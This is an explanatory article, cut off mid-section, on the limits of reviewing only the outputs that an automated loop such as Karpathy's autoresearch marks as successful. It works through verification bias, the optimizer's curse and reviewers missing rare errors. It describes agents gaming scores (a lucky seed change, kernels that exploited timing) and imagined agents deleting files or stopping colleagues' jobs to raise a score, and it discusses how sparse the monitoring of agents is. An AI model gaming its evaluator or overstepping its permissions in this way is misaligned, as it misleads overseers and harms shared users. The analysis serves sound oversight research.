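# What goes unseen when people review only the outputs an automated system marks as successful

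## How review triggered by success works

In success-triggered review, a person inspects an output only if an automated system has marked it as promising. People use it where software produces candidates faster than anyone can read them, such as program changes, proofs, chemical recipes, trading strategies or articles. The evaluator is the automated score, test or judge that decides which outputs are promising. Outputs it marks as promising are flagged, and the rest are unflagged.

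Many such pipelines are automated loops that repeatedly generate candidates, score them and keep the best, without a person at each step. Laboratories built such loops before language models could write code. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that used the results of each round of experiments to choose the next. Loops that run entirely on a computer are easier to follow, and one of the best known is only a few hundred lines of code.

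### One loop, step by step

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released that loop in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself) a small working set-up for training another, much smaller language model. Three files matter. One holds the data preparation and the code that measures results, and the agent has instructions to leave it alone. Another, train.py, holds the small model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of plain-language guidance that the person writes. The agent then goes round this cycle:

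1. It picks an idea, such as a different learning rate or a deeper network, and edits train.py accordingly.
2. It trains the small model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor.
3. The measuring code computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the edit stays and becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent restores the previous version.
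5. It starts again with another idea.

The system runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, and leaves a log for the person to read in the morning. The log has a line for every run, including discarded and crashed ones, but each line holds little more than a score and a short description. If the person opens only the changes that were kept, their review is triggered by success.

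VentureBeat reported that one overnight session of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 improvements. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Karpathy applied those 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. A person who read only the 20 would have seen about 3% of what the agent tried.

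The design spread quickly. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) reduces it to four steps (modify, verify, keep or discard, repeat) and lists versions for several other coding agents, and some that accept almost any task. Kahn quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents can work this way on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

The evaluator in such a loop determines both what a person reads and what the next experiment builds on. A bad change that slips through becomes part of the baseline, and when the agent drops a good change, any later ideas that needed it are lost too. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the score used to decide what to keep is also the score the log shows as progress.

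### Four outcomes, and a fifth matter outside them

Here, an output is sound if it actually has the property the person wants, which in Karpathy's case is being a better way to train the model. Every output is either flagged or unflagged, and either sound or unsound.

| | Sound | Not sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (kept, and a person reads it) | Flagged and sound: a change that also speeds up training of a larger model | Flagged and flawed: a change that improved the score by luck or by a trick |
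| **Unflagged** (discarded, and nobody reads it) | Unflagged and sound: a good change that scored badly in its five minutes | Unflagged and unsound: a change that did nothing, did harm or crashed |

Within days, *autoresearch* produced a flawed result that was marked as an improvement. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a reader pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on Karpathy's chart came from the agent changing the random seed from 42 to 137. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting values. Changing it produces a new random draw. The score went down, but the training method was no better than before, and Karpathy noted after a later session that seed 137 had not helped there.

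Besides luck, a false success can come from reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) treats it as a familiar fault of loops with a single score, and gives narrowing the validation set as one method. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* describes a case from the company Recursive, whose system was searching for faster kernels, the small functions that run in parallel on a graphics processor. Some candidates looked fast because they stored earlier answers or exploited details of the timing, and Recursive had to tighten its correctness checks before the measured speeds were meaningful. AI Engineer also observes that Karpathy's ban on editing the measuring code is an instruction to the agent, and does not prove that anything would stop an agent that ignored it.

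Sound results are harder to find among the unflagged changes because nobody looks there, but it is easy to see how they could arise. A five-minute limit favours changes that help quickly, so a larger model that learns slowly at first but overtakes the others after an hour would lose every comparison. A modest improvement could also lose because of an unlucky run. Finding either would require rerunning changes that the agent had already discarded.

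The table omits side effects, which are things a run does to the world or to shared systems that its score does not record. While testing a new learning rate, an agent might fill a shared disk or delete a colleague's file without changing the bits per byte. Such a run can end in any of the four cells. In his guide, Karpathy tells users to start the agent and "disable all permissions", which is convenient for an overnight run but leaves no one to approve or refuse a command. In some uses, the effect on the world is part of the test. VentureBeat described a marketing version in which the agent rewrites a cold email, sends it, measures the rate of positive replies and then keeps or discards the wording, so real people receive the bad emails too.

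Reviewers who follow this rule can miss three kinds of thing: good results that the evaluator discarded, flaws in flagged results, and side effects. Discarded results go unseen because nobody opens them. A flaw in a flagged result goes unseen only if the person who reviews it misses it too. Side effects can go unseen even when a person approves the result of the run that caused them, because the reviewer normally looks at the change and its score. To find a side effect, the reviewer would need the trace, which is the full record of the run's steps, code, intermediate results and abandoned attempts.

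### Review that starts from an alarm, a complaint or a random draw

Alarms can also trigger human review. Under an alarm rule, a monitor watches for signs of trouble and alerts a person when it finds them, whatever the run's score. AI companies monitor their own agents this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors raise roughly 100,000 alerts a week and that people review about 50 transcripts, chosen after further automatic filtering. It estimates that people at OpenAI and Anthropic review less than 0.01% of agent activity. An alarm can expose a side effect in a run that people would never open if they reviewed only successes. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person was looking three minutes later. But alarms catch only trouble that the monitor can detect, and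 they don't flag good ideas in discarded outputs.

Relying on complaints leaves it to the people harmed to notice problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares "police patrols", in which the US Congress inspects what agencies do, with "fire alarms", in which it waits for citizens and interest groups to report a problem. Waiting takes less effort, and McCubbins and Schwartz defended it as a sensible form of oversight. But it works only if someone notices the harm and knows where to report it. The owner of a deleted file may complain, but nobody reports a proof that an evaluator wrongly rejected, because nobody knows it exists.

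Random sampling gives every output a known chance of inspection, including those the evaluator did not flag. It is therefore the natural way to estimate how much the evaluator gets wrong among outputs that people would otherwise ignore, but most of what a reviewer reads will be worthless. Many organisations combine several triggers for review, and the problem arises when success is the only one.

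### Sensitivity, false positive rate, precision and base rate

Doctors get the same four outcomes when they compare a test result with whether the patient has the disease, and *From blue November to broader diagnosis* lays them out in the same two-by-two grid. Most of the terms also come from medicine. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property sought, whether that is being sound or being faulty, that a check flags. An example is the share of sound changes the agent tried that it kept. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the check flags anyway, such as the share of worthless changes that the agent kept. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the property. The base rate is how common something is in the pool under examination, such as the share of sound changes among everything the agent tried.

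*TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI, gives a medical example in which a test's precision is well below its sensitivity. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 12.5%. The paper's figures fit a group of 100 people of whom 20 are ill. The test catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly marks 10 of the 80 healthy people as ill. Only 16 of the 26 positive results are correct, a precision of about 62%. Because healthy people outnumber the sick four to one, even a small error rate among them produces many false positives.

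This is why precision changes with the base rate. Sensitivity and the false positive rate generally stay about the same for a given test, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, while precision falls as the condition becomes rarer. Precision can also fall within a single session of an automated loop, because the easy improvements are found first. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) found that in public logs of loops that modify machine-learning code, 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations, compared with 43% from the sixth onward. If an evaluator's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of the changes it passed would therefore be flawed late in the run than early.

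Success-triggered review has two checks: an evaluator first flags good outputs, and then a person looks for flaws in the flagged ones. For the second check, sensitivity is the share of flawed flagged outputs that the person catches, and the base rate is the share of flagged outputs that are flawed. If the evaluator's precision is 90%, that base rate is 10%.

Reviewers who read flagged outputs carefully can learn the evaluator's precision, because precision depends only on the top row of the table. Sensitivity and the false positive rate both need counts from the bottom row, which nobody collects under this rule. Overall accuracy is no substitute, because a useless evaluator can score very well on it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator that rejected every candidate would have very high accuracy where valid solutions are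 rare.

### Why people adopt the rule

Automated systems can produce candidates faster than experts can review them. One graphics processor can run 100 training experiments in a night. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a figure of more than 1,300 code changes proposed each week by coding agents at the payments company Stripe, and notes that review capacity does not grow just because agents write more. In mathematics, sometimes only a handful of specialists can review a proof, and reading hopeless proofs leaves them less time for promising ones.

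An hour of review is usually best spent on flagged outputs. If one candidate in a hundred is sound, a person reading at random gets through about a hundred for every sound one, but only about two when reading those flagged by an evaluator with a precision of one half. Better evaluators save more work. In the verification method of Nie and colleagues, one step proposes specific errors and another checks whether each is real and serious. Compared with taking a vote among repeated model judgments, this method cut the number of invalid solutions that people would have to review by 46% on average, at the same low rate of wrongly rejected valid ones. Missing a sound output also often does little harm. If a useful tweak to a small language model is missed, its owner loses very little, and the agent may well find it again the following night.

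These are good reasons to read flagged outputs first, but much weaker reasons to read nothing else. Even a small random sample of unflagged outputs provides information that reading more flagged outputs cannot. The value of that information depends on how often evaluators are wrong, and in which direction.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that. Statistical theory can show how large the errors will be under given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a particular pipeline. Experiments on people who search for rare targets measure how many they miss, usually in tasks that differ from reading code or proofs. Investigators who run controlled tests of automated research systems know the right answers in advance, so they can count errors of every kind, but only on tasks they chose themselves. Records of real use in mathematics, laboratory science, trading and online content,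 such as those from one AI system's run on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, tend to be most complete for the outputs that somebody flagged. Incident reports prove that a side effect can happen but give little idea of how often. The most direct evidence comes from people who went back and checked the unflagged cases, because only they can measure what the evaluator discarded.

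## What statistics says about checking only flagged outputs

In a hypothetical example, an automated loop produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are sound. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 140 of the sound outputs and misses the other 60. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 unsound outputs.

| | Sound | Not sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 140 | 490 | 630 |
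| **Unflagged** | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A reviewer who opens every flagged output reads 630, of which 22% are sound. The other 60 sound outputs are among the 9,370 that nobody opens. The arithmetic below assumes, generously, that the reviewer never misjudges an output.

### Why flagged outputs deserve the first reading

If the same person read 630 outputs at random, they would find about 13 sound ones instead of 140. Finding a sound output takes 4.5 readings on average in the flagged pile and about 156 in the unflagged pile. Someone who only wants to find sound outputs, and has time for 630 readings or fewer, should read only flagged ones.

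The advantage comes from the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate, which here is 70 to 5, or 14. Before the evaluator runs, the odds that an output is sound are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 14, giving 14 to 49, or a 22% chance. When sound outputs are rarer, a flag improves more on random reading, even though precision falls. If the pool held 20 sound outputs instead of 200, the evaluator would flag 14 of them along with 499 others, a precision below 3%. But only one output in 500 would be sound, so the flagged pile would be almost 14 times as rich in sound outputs as the pool, compared with 11 times in the original example.

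Random reading is also a poor way to recover the missing 60 sound outputs, and lowering the evaluator's threshold usually works better. Suppose the scores of unsound outputs follow a bell curve, and those of sound outputs follow another of the same width, centred 2.17 standard deviations higher, which reproduces the 70% and the 5%. Lowering the threshold until the evaluator catches 90% of sound outputs would then take about 1,390 more readings and find 40 more sound outputs. That is one for every 35 readings, compared with one in 156 for random reading. But a slightly lower threshold only recovers sound outputs that scored just below the old one, so it will still miss any kind of sound output that the evaluator always scores very low.

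### Why the review log cannot reveal what the evaluator missed

After reading all 630 flagged outputs, the reviewer knows that 140 are sound and 490 are not. The evaluator's sensitivity is 140/(140 + x), where x is the number of sound outputs it discarded. The sensitivity is 100% if x is 0, 70% if x is 60, and 9% if x is 1,400. The reviewer can't tell which is right, because the log would be the same in all three cases. The false positive rate varies much less, from 5.0% if x is 0 to 5.8% if x is 1,400, because most of the unflagged outputs are unsound in every case.

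Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. The definitive test for a disease is often expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients who tested positive on a cheaper or less invasive initial test. Verification bias is the error that results when researchers judge the initial test by those patients alone.

Suppose the reviewer now reads a random 5% of the unflagged outputs, or about 469. On average, 3 of them will be sound. The naive estimate pools everything the reviewer has read. That includes 143 sound outputs, 140 of them flagged, which gives a sensitivity of 98%. It also includes 490 flagged unsound outputs and 466 unflagged unsound outputs, which gives a false positive rate of 51%. Both figures are badly wrong because the reviewer read every flagged output but only one in 20 of the rest, so each of the 3 sound outputs in the sample represents 20 sound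 unflagged outputs.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It starts from Bayes' theorem, which turns a question about sound outputs (what share did the evaluator flag?) into questions about flagged and unflagged ones:

sensitivity = P(flagged) × P(sound | flagged) ÷ [P(flagged) × P(sound | flagged) + P(unflagged) × P(sound | unflagged)]

The vertical bar means "given that". The reviewer can fill in every term on the right. Counting the two piles, without reading any outputs, gives 0.063 for the share flagged and 0.937 for the share unflagged. Reading the flagged pile gives 140/630, and reading the sample gives 3/469. The numerator is then 0.014 and the denominator 0.020, so the estimate is 70%, which is the true value.

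The correction assumes that, within each pile, the outputs people read are as likely to be sound as those they don't. A random draw ensures this on average, but the assumption fails when reviewers pick whatever interests them. Under the bell curves above, a reviewer who read the 469 unflagged outputs with the highest scores would find about 21 of the 60 sound ones. Scaling up from 21 as if the draw had been random gives an estimate of 420 missed sound outputs instead of 60, and a sensitivity of 25%. Someone who recorded the scores could fix this by applying the correction separately within each band of scores, but that isn't possible if the reviewer chose on a hunch and kept no record of it.

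Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analyze data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them also had angiography, the invasive test used to confirm the diagnosis. Of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan, 427 had angiography and 195 of those were ill. Of the 1,265 with a negative scan, 44 had angiography and 5 of those were ill. The naive sensitivity is 195/200, or 97.5%. The correction lowers it to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 93%. The scan's precision stays at 46% because the correction changes only the weight given to the positive and negative groups.

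Precision is reliable only under the same assumption, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that it too becomes unreliable if doctors use other information about the patient to choose whom to check. Arifin and Yusof also tried a method that allows the decision to check a patient to depend on whether the patient was really ill. On the same heart data, it gave a sensitivity of 71% and a precision of 66%. The data alone cannot show which method is right. Reviewers avoid this problem with precision if they read every flagged output, but not if they pick out the attractive ones.

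Even a properly random sample leaves a lot of uncertainty when it turns up only a few missed cases. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) imagined a screening study of 500 patients in which doctors check 40 people with normal results. The corrected sensitivity is 69% if 3 of the 40 turn out to be ill, 77% if 2 do, 87% if 1 does, and 100% if none do. One patient's result should not change the estimate that much in a study of 500 people. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to about 70%.

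The 5% sample in the example has the same weakness. Each sound output the reviewer finds stands for 20, so finding k of them gives an estimate of 140/(140 + 20k). About nine times in ten, k will be between 1 and 6, giving estimates from 88% down to 54%. About one time in 20, the reviewer will find none and conclude that the evaluator misses nothing. The reviewer can therefore use the sample to rule out a disastrous evaluator, but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

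### Selective labels, and training on what people reviewed

People also use review records to choose or train the next evaluator, and the gap does more damage there. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so an algorithm tested on court records is tested only on people whom judges chose to release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as the closely related problem in medicine. The main difference is that people in medicine usually want to measure the accuracy of an existing test, while those studying bail want to predict how a different rule would do. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty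 that the data come from the decision system people hope to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using disagreements among judges. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, the people a lenient judge releases include many whom a strict judge would have held, and their behaviour shows how a stricter rule would have worked. Someone running an automated loop could do something similar by applying a lower bar to a random share of outputs. But neither method provides information about people whom even the most lenient judge would hold, or outputs that fall below even the lowest bar.

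Retraining can make the gap worse while the records appear to improve. Suppose the team in the example trains a second filter on its 630 reviewed outputs and applies it to whatever the old evaluator flags. The filter removes 300 of the 490 unsound outputs and, by mistake, 20 of the 140 sound ones. Precision rises from 22% to 39%. Sensitivity looks like 86% on the reviewed data, where the filter kept 120 of 140 sound outputs. But the combined system catches only 120 of all 200 sound outputs, or 60%, down from 70% with the old evaluator alone. Everyone who relied on the review log would call this an upgrade. They might be right, given how much reading it saves, but they could not tell from the log how many sound outputs the combined system misses.

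Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that there is no general limit to how far such retraining can go wrong. Their proof uses a small example, put here in terms of lending. One in ten applicants is of kind A, the rest are of kind B, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has one adjustable number, its preference for A over B, which runs from zero to some maximum. If the bank could see how every applicant would behave, retraining would set the number to zero. But a bank that starts with even a slight preference for A lends only to A. All its borrowers repay, and the model fits those records best when the preference for A is as strong as possible. One round of retraining therefore moves the number to its maximum, as far as it can get from the right answer, even though no applicant has changed their behaviour and every record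 is accurate.

Their remedy is to keep the rejected cases in the calculation. For each one, the bank supplies a range for the probability of repayment and trains against the worst case within it. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full information would give, and the bound shrinks as the ranges narrow or as the bank rejects fewer people. In simulated lending, this came close to training with every outcome known. However, a team that has never opened an unflagged output has little basis for setting narrow ranges. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) takes a more direct approach by adding some randomness to the decisions, so that cases the current rule would reject sometimes produce an outcome to learn from.

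### Why the winning score is usually too high

So far the example has treated the evaluator as a yes-or-no test, but most loops produce a numerical score. This leads to a different error among the flagged outputs. Even when every score is right on average, the option with the best estimated score tends to turn out worse than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

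*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short version of the proof, which doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. Call the top-scoring option A and the option that is truly best B. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's score exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. B is the same option however the scores fall, so its error averages zero, and A's error must average zero or more. A's error averages more than zero whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

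To see how large the error is, write each score as X = V + E, where V is the output's true value and E is noise. In Karpathy's loop, V would be how much a change really improves training, and E would be the luck of the random seed. Suppose V and E follow bell curves and are independent, and that E averages zero. The best guess of V from X is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and X divided by the variance of X. Because the noise is independent of V, that covariance is just the variance of V. So

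expected true value = m + k(X − m), with k = var(V) ÷ [var(V) + var(E)]

where m is the average true value in the pool. The formula pulls every score towards the average by the factor k, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage. If luck and real quality vary equally, k is one half, and an output that scores 3 points above average is probably only 1.5 points better. If real differences have a third of the spread of the noise, k is one tenth and 90% of any lead is luck. An automated loop tends to drift in that direction as it uses up the large improvements and goes on testing small ones with the same noisy measurement.

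In the extreme case, all the candidates are equally worthless and k is zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's first examples, in which the best of 3 such candidates scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 10 scores 1.54 too high. For N candidates, the exact average is the integral of x · N · F(x)^(N−1) · f(x), where f is the bell curve and F(x) is the share of it below x. A good approximation is the point with a fraction (N − 3/8)/(N + 1/4) of the bell curve below it. A cruder formula, √(2 ln N), is too high but shows how slowly the maximum grows with N.

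| Worthless candidates tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The best of 1,000 worthless candidates scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average. A single worthless candidate would do that well about once in 1,700 tries, so a reviewer who sees only the winner, and doesn't know how many others there were, will find it very impressive. Traders face this problem when they choose among many strategies by backtesting, which estimates how each would have done on past prices.

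Real differences between the candidates reduce the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation of noise apart and reported an average disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. With gaps of two standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.21. With gaps of three, it nearly vanishes because the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

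When every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers expectations without changing the order, so a reviewer would still read the same outputs. When some scores are noisier than others, as when one candidate was tested on far fewer examples, the noisy scores are over-represented at the top, and shrinkage changes the order. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) handles this by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. Shrinkage also requires a realistic estimate of how spread out the true values are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people usually overestimate this spread and so shrink too little. The spread is easiest to judge from the scores of all candidates, which is one good reason to keep the log of discarded runs even if nobody opens the runs themselves.

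Testing the winner again is simpler. A new, independent score played no part in the selection, so it is right on average. In the 10,000-output example, suppose the team retests the 630 flagged outputs and the evaluator makes its errors independently the second time. The evaluator then passes 98 of the 140 sound outputs and about 25 of the 490 others. Precision rises from 22% to 80%, with 630 more tests and no human reading. The retest also discards 42 sound outputs, in addition to the original 60.

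### Why searching harder can fill the flagged pile with errors

A retest removes luck, but it doesn't catch an output that scores well by exploiting a fault in the evaluator, because the exploit will work again. Making the standard stricter also affects luck and exploitation in opposite ways. The earlier example of two bell curves can show this if 20 of the 9,800 unsound outputs exploit a bug and score far above everything else.

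| Bar, in standard deviations above the average unsound output | Sound outputs flagged | Precision if errors are only luck | Precision with 20 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 (the original bar) | 140 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 41 | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 7 | 96% | 25% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 99% | 2% |

At the original bar, a reviewer would hardly notice the 20 exploits among 490 unsound outputs. At a very strict bar, exploits are almost all that is left. A loop that keeps only its top-scoring candidate is in effect applying a strict bar like those at the bottom of this table, and the bar gets stricter the longer the loop searches. If each candidate has a 0.2% chance of being an exploit that beats every honest score, the chance that the winner of N candidates is an exploit is 1 − 0.998^N. That is 2% after 10 candidates, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026)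 proves a general version for systems that submit their top-scoring candidate. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the submission is correct approaches the evaluator's precision at the very top of its score range, which is the share of outputs scored there that are correct.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

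In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot's control model propose up to 75 movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each movement, and the robot made the one with the best predicted score. The researchers put deliberate errors into the simulator, then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate one. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the accurate simulator's score fell from just above zero to just below it. The researchers also tested a rule that only chose movements the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. With position errors in the simulator, the same increase in candidates raised the number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe from 95 to 161, and no filter relying on the same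 predictions could have caught these movements.

Yet across all 60 tasks, even with the flawed simulator, the share of episodes that the robot finished safely rose from 43.8% with 1 candidate to 47.0% with 75. The large reversals came from tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed the effect. Searching more candidates therefore does not always make results worse, but an average over many tasks can hide the ones where it does.

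With a pass-or-fail evaluator, more attempts at a problem hit a ceiling instead. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes, and a the chance that it both passes and is correct. If the system submits any one of the attempts that passed, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after N attempts is (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]. The bracket is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and a/s is the precision. If we treat the example's outputs as attempts at a single problem, a is 0.014 and s is 0.063. Ten attempts give an 11% chance of success and 100 give 22%, where it stays however many more are made. After 100 attempts there is an 87% chance that at least one is correct, so most of the time the system has a correct attempt but submits a different one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that false positives impose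 such a ceiling no matter how much computing is used. For programming tasks checked by incomplete tests, they found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once wrong answers were penalized.

Across many problems, the share of passes that are false does rise with the number of attempts, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts tend to be the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies mathematics problems on which a model's answer first passes the check after many attempts. Suppose the evaluator passes every correct answer and also a fraction e of wrong ones. If only one attempt in N passes, the share of passes that are false is e(N − 1)/(1 − e). For an evaluator that wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, this is 9% when N is 10 and 49% when N is 50. It reaches 100% when N is 100, because wrong answers alone would produce one pass in a hundred. A success after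 99 failed attempts may excite a reviewer most, but it also most needs checking.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either, because their mistakes overlap. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments lowers the achievable precision whenever it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right answers accepted. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

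### Harmful runs that nobody opens

Side effects need a separate calculation because they don't depend on whether an output is sound. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 runs damage something outside the task, regardless of their score. The evaluator flags these 100 runs at the same 6.3% rate as the rest, so reviewers open the outputs of about 6 and never see the other 94. The flagged runs are still representative in how often damage occurs. If reviewers read the traces and notice the damage, they will find it in 1% of the runs they open and can correctly estimate the total at about 100.

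That inference fails when harm and score are correlated. An agent that runs out of disk space might delete other people's files and crash anyway. If harmful runs always end without a score, reviewers will find no damage in 630 runs and could reasonably conclude that the system is safe. Harm can also raise the score. An agent that stopped a colleague's jobs to free up the processor would get more training done in its five minutes.

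| How harm relates to the score | Harmful runs opened, out of 100 | Harmful share of opened runs | Total that reviewers would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | about 6 | 1% | about 100 |
| Harmful runs always crash | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Harm raises the score, and the evaluator flags half | 50 | 7% | about 740 |

Reviewers are most likely to discover the problem in the last case, provided they read the traces. That case also harms the system's behaviour the most, because the loop keeps those runs and builds on them.

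Including harm in the score does not fully solve this. Khattar and colleagues gave safety and task progress equal weight, and their robot still sometimes chose a movement the simulator had correctly predicted to be unsafe, because progress outweighed the penalty. They point out that this can happen even with a perfect evaluator.

Averages are also a poor guide when one bad run can cause most of the damage. If a single run in the 10,000 wipes a shared database, and this is unrelated to its score, there is a 6.3% chance that its output is among the flagged outputs.

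### When the rule loses little

Success-triggered review works well if the evaluator is exact. With a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, the flagged outputs would be exactly the 200 sound ones, and more searching would not add false successes. In the frying pan task, an accurate simulator raised safe completion to 100%, while the faulty one left it near zero. Many evaluators avoid only one kind of error. A program that checks formal proofs should never pass an invalid one, which rules out false successes for the statement it was given, but a loop could still discard a good idea because the agent failed to write it in a form the program accepts.

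The rule also loses little if a missed success has little value. In the example, reading the flagged pile is worthwhile if a sound output is worth more than 4.5 readings, while reading the unflagged pile to find sound outputs is worthwhile only if each is worth more than 156. For outputs worth something in between, which surely include most small improvements to software, a person looking for good outputs should read only the flagged pile. The solution to a famous problem could easily be worth more than 156 readings. A second try cuts the 60 missed outputs to 18 if the loop produces the same ideas again and the evaluator's errors are independent, but it recovers none if the evaluator missed them because it consistently rejects that class of ideas. Calculating the figure of 156 also requires knowing that the unflagged pile contains 60 sound outputs, which the team can learn only by reading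 some of it.

For side effects, containment matters most. If every run takes place on a disposable machine with no network connection, shared disk or credentials, the 94 harmful runs that nobody opens can damage only the machines they run on.

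## Experiments on how well people catch rare errors

In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that a reviewer who opens a flawed output always notices the flaw. In practice, reviewers miss some flaws, and they tend to miss a larger share when flaws are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A better evaluator makes flaws rarer among the outputs it marks as successful, so improving it can make reviewers less likely to notice the flaws that remain.

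### The prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare in 2005. Their volunteers searched for a target object in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of airport baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Nine months after the clinical phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in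 one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other 8.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and her co-authors argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. That is reasonable, but a radiologist who knows that no woman will be called back may also feel freer to call a doubtful image abnormal. The 30% figure is also not an estimate of how many cancers radiologists ordinarily miss, because some of the 50 cancers were on mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal.

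The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may come from what the items looked like. Still, a person reading flagged code is in a similar position, because flaws as a group may be fairly common while each kind is very rare.

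Not every experiment finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

### Why people miss more when targets are rare

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how willing they are to say that a target is there. It treats each picture as giving the searcher some amount of evidence for a target. The amounts follow two overlapping bell curves, like the evaluator's scores in the earlier example, and the searcher says "present" when the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

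d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

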